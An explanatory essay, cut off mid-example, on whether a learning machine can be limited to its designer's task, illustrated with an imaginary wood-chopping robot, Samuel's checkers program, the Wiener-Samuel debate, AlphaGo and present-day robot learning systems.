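# Can a learning system be limited to its designer's task?

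## What does it mean for a learning machine to have a task?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs whose performance improves with experience. People usually build such a program for a particular job, such as filtering spam, playing a board game or moving a robot's arm. What the finished program can do sometimes differs from the job its designer had in mind, and much work in machine learning, control engineering and AI safety concerns this difference.

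In an imaginary example, a designer builds a robot that learns to chop wood. It splits 50 logs an hour and leaves 400 split logs behind it after an eight-hour day. The designer wants it to learn, because logs differ and axes go blunt, but wants it to do nothing except chop wood. It should not start stacking the logs, or even suggest a better way of chopping.

Whether a learning system can be limited to its designer's task depends on what "learn", "task" and "better way" mean, and each of these terms has more than one meaning.

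### Learning as improvement

The standard definition of learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. In the lecture slides for the book, Mitchell (1997) summarizes it as improving with experience at some task. An Imperial College London course page, *Definitions of Machine Learning*, reproduces the formal version, in which a program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. In Mitchell's own example, a checkers program, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games it wins in a world tournament, and E is practice against itself. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Example: Robot Driving*, applies the definition to a car. T is driving on a four-lane highway by camera, P is the average distance before a human overseer spots an error,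 and E is a recording of what a human driver saw and how that driver steered.

For the wood-chopping robot, the task is splitting logs, the measure might be logs per hour, and the experience is the robot's record of its swings and what each one did to the log. Suppose that after a month the robot still splits 50 logs an hour, wastes as many swings as it did on its first day, and has not improved by any other measure. Then it has not learned to chop, even if it has stored a lot of data, because learning a task means getting better at it. So a designer cannot have a robot that learns to chop but never finds a better way of chopping.

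This is less of a problem for the designer than it seems, because the definition ties improvement to a particular measure. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 7.1*, distinguish three ways a learner can improve: it can do more things, do things more accurately, or do them faster. Learners often improve in only some of these ways. If someone caps the speed of the robot's arm, the robot can keep splitting exactly 50 logs an hour forever and still learn to split more of them at the first blow. The definition also doesn't require improvement to continue indefinitely, so a robot can learn for a month and then stop.

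Mitchell's checkers program is worth opening up, because it is small enough to see everything that learning can touch. The program never practises in a world tournament. What it learns is a formula that estimates how good a board position is, on a scale where a won game is worth 100, a lost one −100 and a draw 0. The formula adds up six features of the board (the number of black pieces, of red pieces, of black kings, of red kings, and of pieces of each colour under threat), each multiplied by a weight, plus one constant. After looking at a position, the program adjusts each weight by this rule:

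new weight = old weight + c × feature × error

Here c is a small constant, say 0.1, and the error is the program's estimate for the next position minus its estimate for this one. If the program rates a board at 20 and the next one at 30, the error is 10. If two red pieces are under threat, the weight on threatened red pieces goes up by 0.1 × 2 × 10, or 2. Over many games, these updates can make the program better at checkers. But they change only the seven weights, so no amount of play will lead the program to rewrite the update rule or tell its opponent about a better opening.

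The program adjusts to reduce the error in its estimates, but Mitchell cares about tournament wins. Mitchell raises this worry in the slides, asking whether the training experience represents the performance goal. We therefore need to distinguish the *task*, which is the job as the system's designer understands it, from the *objective*, which is the measure of success that the system is trained or instructed to raise. The objective can go up even when the system does the task badly.

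### What the designer decides

Textbooks divide the design of a learner slightly differently. Mitchell lists four choices: the training experience, the function to learn, how to represent it, and the learning algorithm. *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter in an MIT textbook on computer vision, lists three: what counts as success, which mappings from input to output are candidates, and how to search among them. A robot's designer has more choices to make, because the robot moves about in the world and may go on learning there.

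The *action space* comes second, after the objective. It is everything the system can do, physically or digitally. For the chopping robot, this includes using its arm, its wheels if it has any, its loudspeaker and its network connection. Speaking is also an action, so a robot with no means of producing words cannot suggest anything, however much it has learned.

The *search space* is the set of methods that the learner can represent and therefore find, where a method is any way of doing the task, from the force of a swing to the choice of tool. Poole and Mackworth's textbook puts the point flatly in its section *Learning Issues* (2023): "only models that can be represented are considered". The MIT chapter has a nice illustration. Give a learner some points on a graph and ask it to predict new ones. One learner searches over straight lines, which means over two numbers, slope and height. Another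 searches over every Python program up to some length. Both may come back with the same line, but the second could have come back with almost anything that runs. It also has a far harder search to do. According to *Learning Issues*, very rich representations need a great deal of data, so designers have a practical reason to keep the search space small even if they don't care about restraint at all. (How tightly a small space really confines a learner is a harder question than it seems.)

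The *learning procedure* is the rule by which experience changes the robot's *policy*. The policy is the rule, fixed or learned, by which the robot chooses an action in each situation. An MIT course page, *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004), separates the two. A "performance element" selects actions, a "learning element" improves it, and a "critic" gives feedback on how well things went against some standard. The page also lists a "problem generator", which suggests experiments. This component should concern the designer. A robot that only repeats its current swing gets no evidence about any other swing, so many learners contain a component whose whole function is to propose something untried. These are proposals for a better method, even though they go to the robot's own arm and not to a person.

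The designer also picks the training experience. A driving system that learns from recordings of a human driver gets examples only of what that human did, while a checkers program that plays against itself generates games no human has played. The designer also decides whether the system keeps learning in use. A *frozen system* finishes learning before anyone puts it to work and doesn't change afterward. A chopping robot frozen in June will chop the same way in December, apart from the effects of wear on its joints.

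### Four robots

The designer's wish means something different for each kind of machine, and four versions of the robot cover most of the range.

The simplest robot runs a fixed program, as similar factory robots have for decades. Moore (2022) describes a welding arm that waits in its home position until a door panel arrives, makes a series of welds at preset locations, returns home, and repeats this for the next panel. The simplest robot works the same way, but with a log instead of a panel and a swing instead of welds. It does not learn, so it serves mainly as a comparison.

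Moore writes about the next step up, iterative learning control. When a machine repeats the same motion, this technique uses the repetitions to make it follow the intended path more closely. The second robot is a *tuner* of this sort. Someone else has chosen the swing, and the robot adjusts a few numbers, such as force, angle and height, from one log to the next.

The third version starts with no swing and learns one by reward, a method engineers call reinforcement learning. It tries movements, receives a score for each outcome (for example, points for splitting a log), and shifts its policy towards whatever scored well. According to the MIT chapter, such a learner usually has to collect its own training data by acting. In this version, learning can alter the entire mapping from camera image to arm movement.

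The fourth robot runs on a *general-purpose model*, which is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Kadam and Parsa (2026) recount in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that researchers used to train a separate policy for every robot, task and environment. Developers now often take a model that already handles images and language and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, until it also outputs movements. RT-2, the first model of this kind, expressed robot actions as text tokens, the same units it used for words. Some of the newer open models can be fine-tuned on a single consumer graphics card, so even a designer on a small budget may well start with a machine that can do many things besides chopping.

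A model can even control a robot without robot training. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to robot arms with no specialised action policy in between. The model looked at camera images, issued a movement command, saw the result and issued another. On real hardware it handled basic pick-and-place jobs reliably, but without demonstrations it succeeded in only 40% of trials overall. On a simulated benchmark that demands precise turning and alignment, its success rate was 11.1%. The fourth robot therefore exists, but it is not yet reliable enough to use an axe.

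| Version | What learning can change | Ways of telling anyone | Does it learn in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Nothing | None | No |
| Tuner | A few numbers that shape the swing | None, though an engineer can read the stored numbers | Yes, log by log |
| Reward learner | The whole policy for moving the arm | None, unless the designer adds one | If the designer allows it |
| General-purpose model | In training, nearly everything it does | Speech and text | Partly, even with its parameters frozen |

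The bottom-right entry needs explaining because this robot's model seems to learn even when its stored parameters don't change. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra demonstrations as part of its input, including video frames, descriptions of the steps and recorded movements, and found that it could pick up simple manipulation strategies from them. By Mitchell's definition this still looks like learning, since the model's performance improves with experience. Freezing the parameters therefore gives less assurance for this robot than for the other three, at least while its input can include new examples or a record of earlier work.

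People often sort these machines into narrow AI, which handles one task or a small family of tasks, and general AI, which could handle any task a person can. The first three robots are plainly narrow, and the fourth is a narrow use of a much broader system. These labels describe how many tasks a system can do, but the designer is worried about how the system does any one of them, because even a robot that can only chop might find a way of chopping that nobody expected.

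### Five things "never proposes a better method" could mean

The designer's wish breaks into at least five separate claims about the robot:

- It never finds a better method.
- It never adopts one.
- It never tells anyone about one.
- It never changes how it learns.
- It never changes its goal.

Whether a system finds a better method depends mostly on its search space, its training experience and how much its learning procedure experiments. Claiming that the robot will never find a better method rules out learning, because Mitchell's definition requires a learner to improve with experience, and the tuner finds a better swing every time it improves. The designer can sensibly ask that the robot find no better method *outside* some boundary, so that it may change the angle of the blow but never the tool. Even that is hard to apply to the general-purpose model, because its training data may have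 included hydraulic log splitters before it ever saw a log, so it doesn't need to discover them on the job.

A robot adopts a method when its policy changes. This depends on whether learning continues in use and on any steps between the learning procedure and the arm. A robot can find a better method without adopting it. For example, an engineer could have the tuner compute a better setting and write it to a file, while the arm keeps swinging the old way until somebody approves the new setting.

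Whether a system can tell people about better methods depends first on its action space. The tuner has no words, but an engineer who opens its settings file will still learn something about chopping, so a robot can be a source of better methods without suggesting any. The general-purpose model could suggest a method without adopting it. Even if it were frozen and its arm were locked to one approved swing, it could say over the loudspeaker that a hydraulic splitter would be quicker. Removing the loudspeaker would stop the remark, and training the model to keep quiet might too, but there is no reason to expect the two fixes to be equally dependable.

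A robot can change how it learns only if something it does can alter its learning procedure. The checkers program adjusts its seven weights, but the constant c, the six features and the update rule stay as Mitchell wrote them. Designers can also build systems that change their own learning procedure. The MIT chapter describes metalearning as "learning applied to learning", and one of the open issues on Mitchell's 1997 list was how systems might alter their own representations. *Self-modification* is a system changing its own program or learning procedure, beyond the ordinary updating of a policy. A robot could also modify itself through its action space, if somebody gives it the means to edit the files it runs on.

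The claim about goals assumes that the robot has a goal to change, so it may be harder to secure than it looks. It seems the easiest to secure because the designer writes the objective and can leave it alone.

### Does the robot have a goal at all?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questioned that assumption in an essay, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). He imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. Its program makes it move forward, sweep the camera around and fire at any part of the scene where the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say the robot is trying to rid the world of blue things.

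If the robot is in a room with a grey projector that displays a hologram of a blue object, it fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If it is fitted with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it starts shooting yellow things and does nothing to get rid of the lens. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which understands what a hologram is, but the robot behaves as before because its code has not changed. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and the goal belonged to the people who built it.

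In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a different robot that behaves the same way but does have a goal. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. If the two robots can fire the same shots, then behaviour alone won't always show whether a machine has a goal, and someone has to look at how it picks its actions.

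If someone puts a painted concrete cylinder on the wood-chopping robots' block, the fixed program will keep swinging at it, because it only executes chopping and has no goal that could drift. The tuner would respond to the failed blows, perhaps by swinging harder, so it does steer towards a result, but only by adjusting its few numbers. The reward learner is harder to classify. It was trained on an objective, but training produces a policy, which might only carry out movements that used to score well. Keeping the objective unchanged in the training code is easy, but it doesn't determine what the policy will do when concrete replaces the logs.

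Alexander's picture no longer fits the general-purpose model. The clever side module in the essay could only observe, because it had no connection to the laser. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the same model interprets the scene and issues commands to the arm, so recognising the concrete for what it is can change the next swing.

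## Can a learner find methods its designer never thought of?

The idea that a machine contains only what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. If it were true, a wood-chopping robot could never find a way of chopping that nobody gave it. Ada Lovelace expressed a similar idea in the 1840s, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions" to originate anything, though it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

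### An argument over what comes out

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted these words in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and answered them in several ways. Lovelace had never seen a machine learn, so she had no reason to think that one could. But Babbage's Analytical Engine was what Turing called a universal machine: with enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can learn, the Analytical Engine could have too, given the right program.

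Some people object instead that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. His more serious point was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A child can learn the rules of checkers in ten minutes without learning which openings are sound, although the rules determine that. So a machine that only works out the consequences of its instructions can still produce something that nobody knew.

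Turing argued that a machine can learn even if its rules fix how it responds to everything, because learning changes only the less fundamental rules. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. In machine learning terms, the policy changes while the learning procedure stays the same, except in more complicated systems that rewrite their own learning procedure. Turing also expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour.

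Ten years later, when there was a real learning machine to discuss, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. One of his main examples was an IBM checkers program that became clearly better than its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener granted that the program could consider only a rigid set of factors. But people who had played against it found it original, both in its tactics and in how it weighted those factors, and Wiener concluded that such machines escape the complete control of their makers.

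The programmer, an IBM engineer named Arthur Samuel, disagreed. Four months later he replied in *Science*, which had published Wiener's article. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his central claim: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces more of the reply, in which Samuel makes an exception for the occasional malfunction and says a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

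Samuel concedes a lot with that last phrase. Everything a learner finds comes from its instructions and experience through rules that somebody wrote, so a learner could astonish its programmer daily and still fit his description. Wiener also conceded that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But he worried that they might understand what the machine had done only long after it had finished.

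So Wiener and Samuel in effect agreed that a program's behaviour follows from what its programmer wrote, but they disagreed about whether that is enough to give the programmer control. Wiener's argument that it is not seems stronger, because someone deciding whether to switch the machine on cannot use a consequence that nobody has worked out. But Samuel's slogan contains something true about limits, as his own program shows.

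Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's late concern with automation as almost paranoid and his fears as largely unjustified, and also faulted Wiener's 1952 writing for underestimating what computers would be able to do.

### The program that beat its author

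Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had already described the program in enough detail to test both men's claims. The program looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 when captures were pending. It scored the positions it could reach and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of terms, as in the much simpler seven-weight program in Mitchell's textbook.

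Samuel said he gave the program the rules of the game, a "sense of direction", and an incomplete list of features that might matter. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play eventually leads to a win, so a program that looks only for winning positions can go on playing and never finish the game. To give it a sense of direction, Samuel had the program lower the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, so that near wins scored higher than distant ones.

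The list contained 38 terms. One compared how many pieces each side had on eight central squares, and another compared the holes in each side's formation. Twenty-seven terms were simple measures like these, and the other 11 each combined two simple measures. At any moment, 16 terms were in use and 22 were in reserve.

Piece advantage, a term outside the list, rewarded the program for having more pieces than its opponent, and the program could not change it. Samuel described it as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at that game. The learning procedure adjusted the scoring so that the score of the present position would match the score a few moves later. Without the fixed term, the program could have achieved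 a perfect match by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes, and learned nothing about checkers.

The procedure worked like this. The program saved its score for the current position. After its move and the opponent's reply, it looked ahead from the new position and computed a second score, which was usually more trustworthy because it drew on later stages of the game. If the second score was higher, the first had been too low, and the terms that had counted in the position's favour deserved more weight. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of the difference between the two scores:

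new correlation = old correlation + (s − old correlation) / N

Here, s is +1 if the two signs agreed and −1 if they didn't, and N starts at 16 and rises to at most 256 as the games go on. After one agreement, a term with a correlation of 0.2 moves to 0.25 when N is 16, but only to about 0.203 when N is 256. Early experience therefore changes the program much faster than later experience. The program then gave the most weight to the term with the highest correlation and set the others in proportion. It used powers of two, which turned small differences in correlation into large differences in weight.

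The program also changed which terms it used. After every move, it recorded a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. It made a replacement once every eight moves on average, so a rejected term got another chance after about 176 moves.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula during the game, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero, on the assumption that the formula was getting worse.

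In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It won three of the first seven, six of the next seven, five of the seven after that and two of the last seven. These counts are a poor guide to Alpha's progress because its opponent kept inheriting Alpha's improvements. Human judgement is more informative. The play was extremely poor in the first seven games. By the third set of seven, fairly good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player.

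The learning was erratic, though. At least 20 different terms held the top position at some point, and two returned to it with their signs reversed, so that the program now counted a feature as bad that it had counted as good, or the reverse. Samuel's repairs included slowing the replacement of terms to one every 32 moves and making the program less likely to credit its own play for gains that came from its opponent's blunders. In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula for some of the games, but the learning was plainly steadier.

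In one sense, the program clearly did find methods that Samuel had never thought of. He had deliberately withheld standard openings and other human advice, and it never learned to play conventionally. Its openings were weak, its middle game was good, and once it was a piece ahead it usually won quickly. After 42 games of the second series, it gave the most weight to a term that Samuel had written but hadn't told it to put first, which combined mobility with control of the centre.

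The program could also choose its 16 terms from the list of 38 in about 22 billion ways, even before setting their weights. No one could have checked how each combination would play checkers, so Samuel could predict little from the list about how the program would end up playing.

In another sense the program found nothing new, because it could not add to its list of 38 terms. Samuel anticipated the complaint that a real learner should invent its own terms, and answered that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised". He also admitted that expert players seemed to use some concepts he had been unable to define well enough to program. If one of those concepts was missing from the list and no mixture of the 38 terms could stand in for it, the program could not have learned it, however long it played.

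The endgame may be an example. After 28 games the program still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner. Wiener noticed the same weakness in such machines and blamed their use of one strategy throughout the game, since what matters on a crowded board matters less when few pieces are left. He proposed searching separately for a late-game policy once the number of pieces was small enough. If he was right, more practice with the old formula would have helped very little, because somebody had to change what the program could learn.

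### How much can learning recover?

The same reasoning applies to chopping wood. The imaginary robot splits 50 logs an hour. Suppose that the best possible swing, with this arm and this axe, would give 60, and that a hydraulic splitter would give 150 (these figures are invented too). The robot then falls 100 logs an hour short of the best method available to anyone. If its search space contains only swings, the shortfall divides like this:

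total shortfall = what learning can remove + what the search space rules out

100 = (60 − 50) + (150 − 60) = 10 + 90

Learning can recover 10 of the missing 100 logs an hour. Over an eight-hour day, practice could take the robot from 400 logs to 480, while the splitter would produce 1,200. Better sensors or a cleverer learning procedure might get the robot to 480 sooner but couldn't get it past 480. Statistical learning theory similarly separates estimation error, which comes from learning imperfectly from limited data, from approximation error, which remains even when the learner picks the best candidate it can represent.

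A designer who wants a robot that only chops may find this reassuring. A robot that can represent only swings cannot learn to use the splitter, however long it practises and however much it is rewarded for splitting logs. If the designer later lets the robot adjust where it stands as well, the best figure it can reach might rise from 60 to 70, but the designer will have made that change.

However, the designer can count the 50 logs and look up the speed of a splitter, but usually can't know the 60 in advance. A designer who knew the best swing would have little need for a robot that learns. By choosing the search space, the designer decides what kind of method the robot can find, but still doesn't know which one it will find or how good that method will be.

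A simple description can still include actions the designer doesn't want. Three numbers for force, angle and height describe every sensible swing of the robot's axe, but they also describe swings that miss the log and bury the axe in the block. A designer who pictures only the sensible swings underestimates the robot's search space. To exclude the others, the designer has to limit the numbers themselves, such as by setting a maximum force and a range of permitted angles.

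### Correcting the next stroke

We can follow the improvement exactly in the simplest kind of learner, the tuner with its iterative learning control. Industrial versions usually record the error at every instant of a movement and correct the whole movement, but a single number is enough to see how the method works.

Suppose the designer wants each blow to sink 20 cm into the log. The robot starts with a force setting of 6, which gives a depth of 12 cm, so its first error is 8 cm. Suppose also that each extra unit of force adds 2 cm of depth. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) After each blow the robot applies this rule:

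next force = last force + γ × last error

The learning rate, γ (gamma), sets how strongly the robot reacts to an error. If γ is 0.25 and the error is 8 cm, the robot adds 0.25 × 8, or 2, to the force setting. The second blow, at a setting of 8, goes 16 cm deep, and the error falls to 4 cm. The robot then adds 1, reaches 18 cm, and so on.

To see the general pattern, call the error on blow number k e(k), and let g be the extra depth from one more unit of force. The robot raises the force by γ × e(k), so the depth rises by g × γ × e(k), and the error falls by the same amount:

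e(k+1) = e(k) − γg × e(k) = (1 − γg) × e(k)

Every blow multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − γg. In the example, γg is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the error halves each time, and after ten corrections it is less than a tenth of a millimetre. Other learning rates give quite different results:

| γg | Error on blow 1 (cm) | Blow 2 | Blow 3 | Blow 4 | Blow 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
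| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| 2.2 | 8 | −9.6 | 11.5 | −13.8 | 16.6 |

A negative error means that the axe went too deep. When γg is 1.5, the robot overshoots each time but still converges on 20 cm. At 2, it alternates forever between cutting too deep and too shallow, and above 2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. The errors shrink only if γg is between 0 and 2. Samuel saw a similar instability in his early experiments, when the program compared scores from different versions of its formula. He compared it to an electrical circuit that oscillates because of a delay in its feedback.

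The designer needs to know only that more force gives more depth, and roughly how much more. The robot can then find the right force setting, 10, without the designer knowing it or knowing that g is exactly 2. In this modest way, the robot goes beyond what its designer knew. But the designer chose the target of 20 cm, and nothing in the rule could lead the robot to discover that 15 cm splits a log just as well, let alone that another tool would be quicker.

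Real logs also vary. Suppose differences in the wood randomly make each blow deeper or shallower, typically by 1 cm. Then the robot can't get its typical error below about 1 cm, because it is correcting for the last log while hitting the next one. A high learning rate makes this worse. With γg at 1, which looked perfect in the table, the typical error settles at about 1.4 cm, because the robot adjusts each blow for the full random variation in the previous log. With γg at 0.5 it settles at about 1.15 cm, and with 0.1 at about 1.03 cm, though the robot then takes far longer to correct its original 8 cm error.

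### Why a learner has to experiment

The tuner doesn't need to experiment because it has a target and a miss shows which way to move. A robot that learns by reward has neither a target nor a direction to move in, so it has to try other swings often enough to learn which work better.

Suppose the robot's usual swing works at the first blow 70% of the time, and a swing it has never tried would work 80% of the time (two more invented figures). A robot that always repeats the swing with the best record will never discover the better one. If it tries the new swing only twice, there is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both attempts fail and the robot drops it for good. Learners therefore need some way of returning to options that once looked bad. In the checkers program, the long circuit through Samuel's reserve list served this purpose.

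Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine for a related reason. He treated learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and compared two ways of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic searcher works upwards from 51, while a random searcher picks numbers until one fits. The systematic method is faster on this puzzle, because the only answer is 81, which it reaches in 31 tries, while random picking takes about 149 on average. But Turing argued that a teacher will usually accept many different behaviours, and that a systematic search may have to get through a huge block of useless ones before reaching an acceptable one, while a random search doesn't get stuck in the block.

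Experiments take time away from the robot's best swing. If that swing splits 60 logs an hour and the robot spends a tenth of its time on trial swings that average 40, it will split 58 an hour. Designers often make a learner experiment less as it gains experience, which raises output again but makes the robot slower to detect that its axe has gone blunt.

Improvement tends to level off even without this cost. If practice can bring the robot to at most 60 logs an hour, and each week closes half the remaining gap, its rate goes from 50 to 55, then 57.5, then 58.75. Samuel expected wins to become harder for Alpha as it improved, and by the end he judged that his tests had reached "the stage of diminishing returns".

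A robot whose output has levelled off may still find a better method. A learner can get stuck on a method that beats all similar ones but not some very different one, like a walker in fog who mistakes the nearest hill for the highest. Samuel's program threw away its heaviest weight after three losses to escape this kind of trap. A robot that still experiments could stay at 55 logs an hour for months, then stumble on a different swing and jump to 59. The designer can rule out such a jump only by freezing the robot.

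### When nobody writes the list

At the start of his paper, Samuel distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines, though these were a long way off with the hardware of 1959. The other was to build a highly organised system "designed to learn only certain specific things". He chose the second because it was far more efficient and he could build it straight away, although it would need reprogramming for every new job.

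Hardware eventually became powerful enough for the networks, and the best-known result came from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo looked ahead, as Samuel's program had, but it judged positions with neural networks containing millions of adjustable weights. Its designers supplied some descriptions of the board, such as how many free points a group of stones had next to it, but not a list of what makes a position good. The networks formed their own measures, first from millions of positions in human games and then from games the program played against itself.

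On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Conventional teaching held that such a move gives the opponent too much territory along the side. Professional commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo's network, trained to predict human moves, had estimated the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. The program chose the move anyway because its look-ahead and what it had learned from self-play favoured it. AlphaGo won the game and took the match by four games to one.

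Samuel could have said that DeepMind's engineers put the move in, because they wrote the learning procedure. But Lovelace limited machines to what we know how to order them to do, and none of the engineers knew how to order a machine to play this move. They also couldn't have found it by reading their own work, as someone might at least have tried to do with Samuel's 38 terms. In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games for training. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves, practised against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee. It rediscovered opening sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and came to prefer some that people had not found.

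With a search space this rich, much less of the shortfall is permanently out of reach. Learning can recover far more of it, and the designer can foresee far less of what learning will recover. People may also learn from the machine. AlphaGo could not recommend anything to anyone, but professional players studied its games and adopted some of its ideas.

AlphaGo's 37th move was strange but legal. In a game, AlphaGo could only place a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 board, pass or resign. These few options allowed a vast number of possible games, but learning could not add to them. A robot with an axe has no such rules limiting its actions. It can make any movement its motors allow, including turning the axe round and hammering with the blunt end, and a designer who has only pictured swings may not have thought to rule that out.

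## What do working robots learn on the job?

Forestry already uses machines that decide how to cut wood, so it is a good place to look for real machines like the wood-chopping robot.

### Cutting and lifting wood

A modern harvester grips a standing tree, fells it, and pulls the trunk through its cutting head while knives strip off the branches. Sensors in the head measure the trunk's length and thickness as it passes. The on-board computer has to choose the first cut before the whole trunk has gone through, so it predicts how the rest will taper, often using data from trees the machine has cut recently. It then searches for the combination of log lengths worth the most on the buyer's price list.

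Suppose a trunk has 9 metres of usable wood, and a sawmill pays 50 for a 5-metre log, 36 for a 4.5-metre log and 30 for a 4-metre log (these prices are invented). Two 4.5-metre logs earn 72, while a 5-metre log and a 4-metre log earn 80, so the harvester's computer chooses 5 and 4. If the mill raises its price for 4.5-metre logs to 42, two of them earn 84 and the computer switches. The harvester now cuts the trunk differently without having learned anything, because learning affects only its forecast of the trunk's taper. The makers and the buyer fix the permitted lengths, the prices and the search method, and the operator can overrule the result.

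Learning can play a larger part in controlling a forestry crane. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Forestry Crane Manipulator*, Andersson, Bodin and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train a simulated crane to grasp logs. The policy controlled the crane's actuators directly, and training followed a simple curriculum of increasingly hard exercises. When the researchers supplied the log's position and angle, the best policy grasped it 97% of the time. When they added energy use to the reward, the crane used significantly less energy, took only marginally longer over each log, and moved more smoothly. The researchers had not programmed the smoother motion, which resulted from penalizing energy use during training.

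According to *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing* (2023), log grasping differs from ordinary robotic grasping because a crane often has to pick up several logs at once, in an unstructured place, with a large hydraulic arm exposed to the weather. The literature review in *Towards Reinforcement Learning Based Log Loading Automation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning studies of log loading had concentrated on the grasping motion alone. The review also cites tests on real forestry machinery with a grasping success rate of up to 98.3%, but these don't show that any crane was learning in the forest.

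### Factory arms, bins and living rooms

An industrial arm that swings a heavy welding gun shakes when it stops, and it can't weld until the shaking dies down. Some arms reduce the shaking with iterative learning control. An engineer attaches an accelerometer near the tool and runs the job several times while the controller calculates small corrections that cancel the vibration. The arm can then move faster between welds and finish each part sooner. Afterwards the engineer can remove the sensor, and the arm keeps using the same corrections without learning any more. Engineers decide where the welds go and in what order, so learning only tunes how the arm moves from one weld to the next.

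Picking objects out of a bin is less repetitive, because they lie differently every time. In 2018 Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google described QT-Opt, a system that learned to grasp from about 580,000 attempts by seven robot arms. The researchers fixed the camera, the movements available to the gripper, and the reward, which was 1 if the gripper held something at the end of an attempt and 0 if it didn't. A crude script controlled the first attempts, and the learned policy controlled later ones. On objects not used in training, the final policy succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 78% for Google's earlier system.

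QT-Opt also learned to push objects apart before closing the gripper on one of them, and to try again when an object slipped. Nobody had given it these methods. A reward for holding something at the end was enough to produce them, because a robot that first separates two blocks holds one more often. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) credit this line of work with showing that many robots can collect experience separately while one central learner trains on all of it.

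Robot vacuum cleaners show that a robot can be useful without learning much. Early models drove until they hit something, turned and drove on. Later ones build a map of the home and use it to plan their route. They mostly learn where the walls and furniture are, and their cleaning method stays the same. In 2020, the manufacturer iRobot updated its app to recommend places for the robot to avoid, based on where it had got stuck before, and extra cleaning in pollen season. So a household robot already offers advice about how to do its job better, which is what the designer of the wood-chopping robot wants to prevent. But the advice came from a feature that iRobot's engineers built and could have left out, not from the robot learning to clean.

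### Practising with a general-purpose model

Many of the newest robots, like the fourth wood-chopping robot, run on a general-purpose model, but such models are often too slow or unreliable for a business to use. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such models, tested whether practice could make them faster and more reliable. Their robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes.

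The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task, then let it attempt the task. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake. An attempt lost one point for every time step it took and many more if it failed, so the objective rewarded speed as well as success.

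One score for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements were good. So the researchers trained another network, called a value function, to look at the scene and predict how many steps remained. Suppose it predicts 80 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 60 (invented figures). The robot has spent ten steps and come 20 steps closer to finishing, so it did ten steps better than expected:

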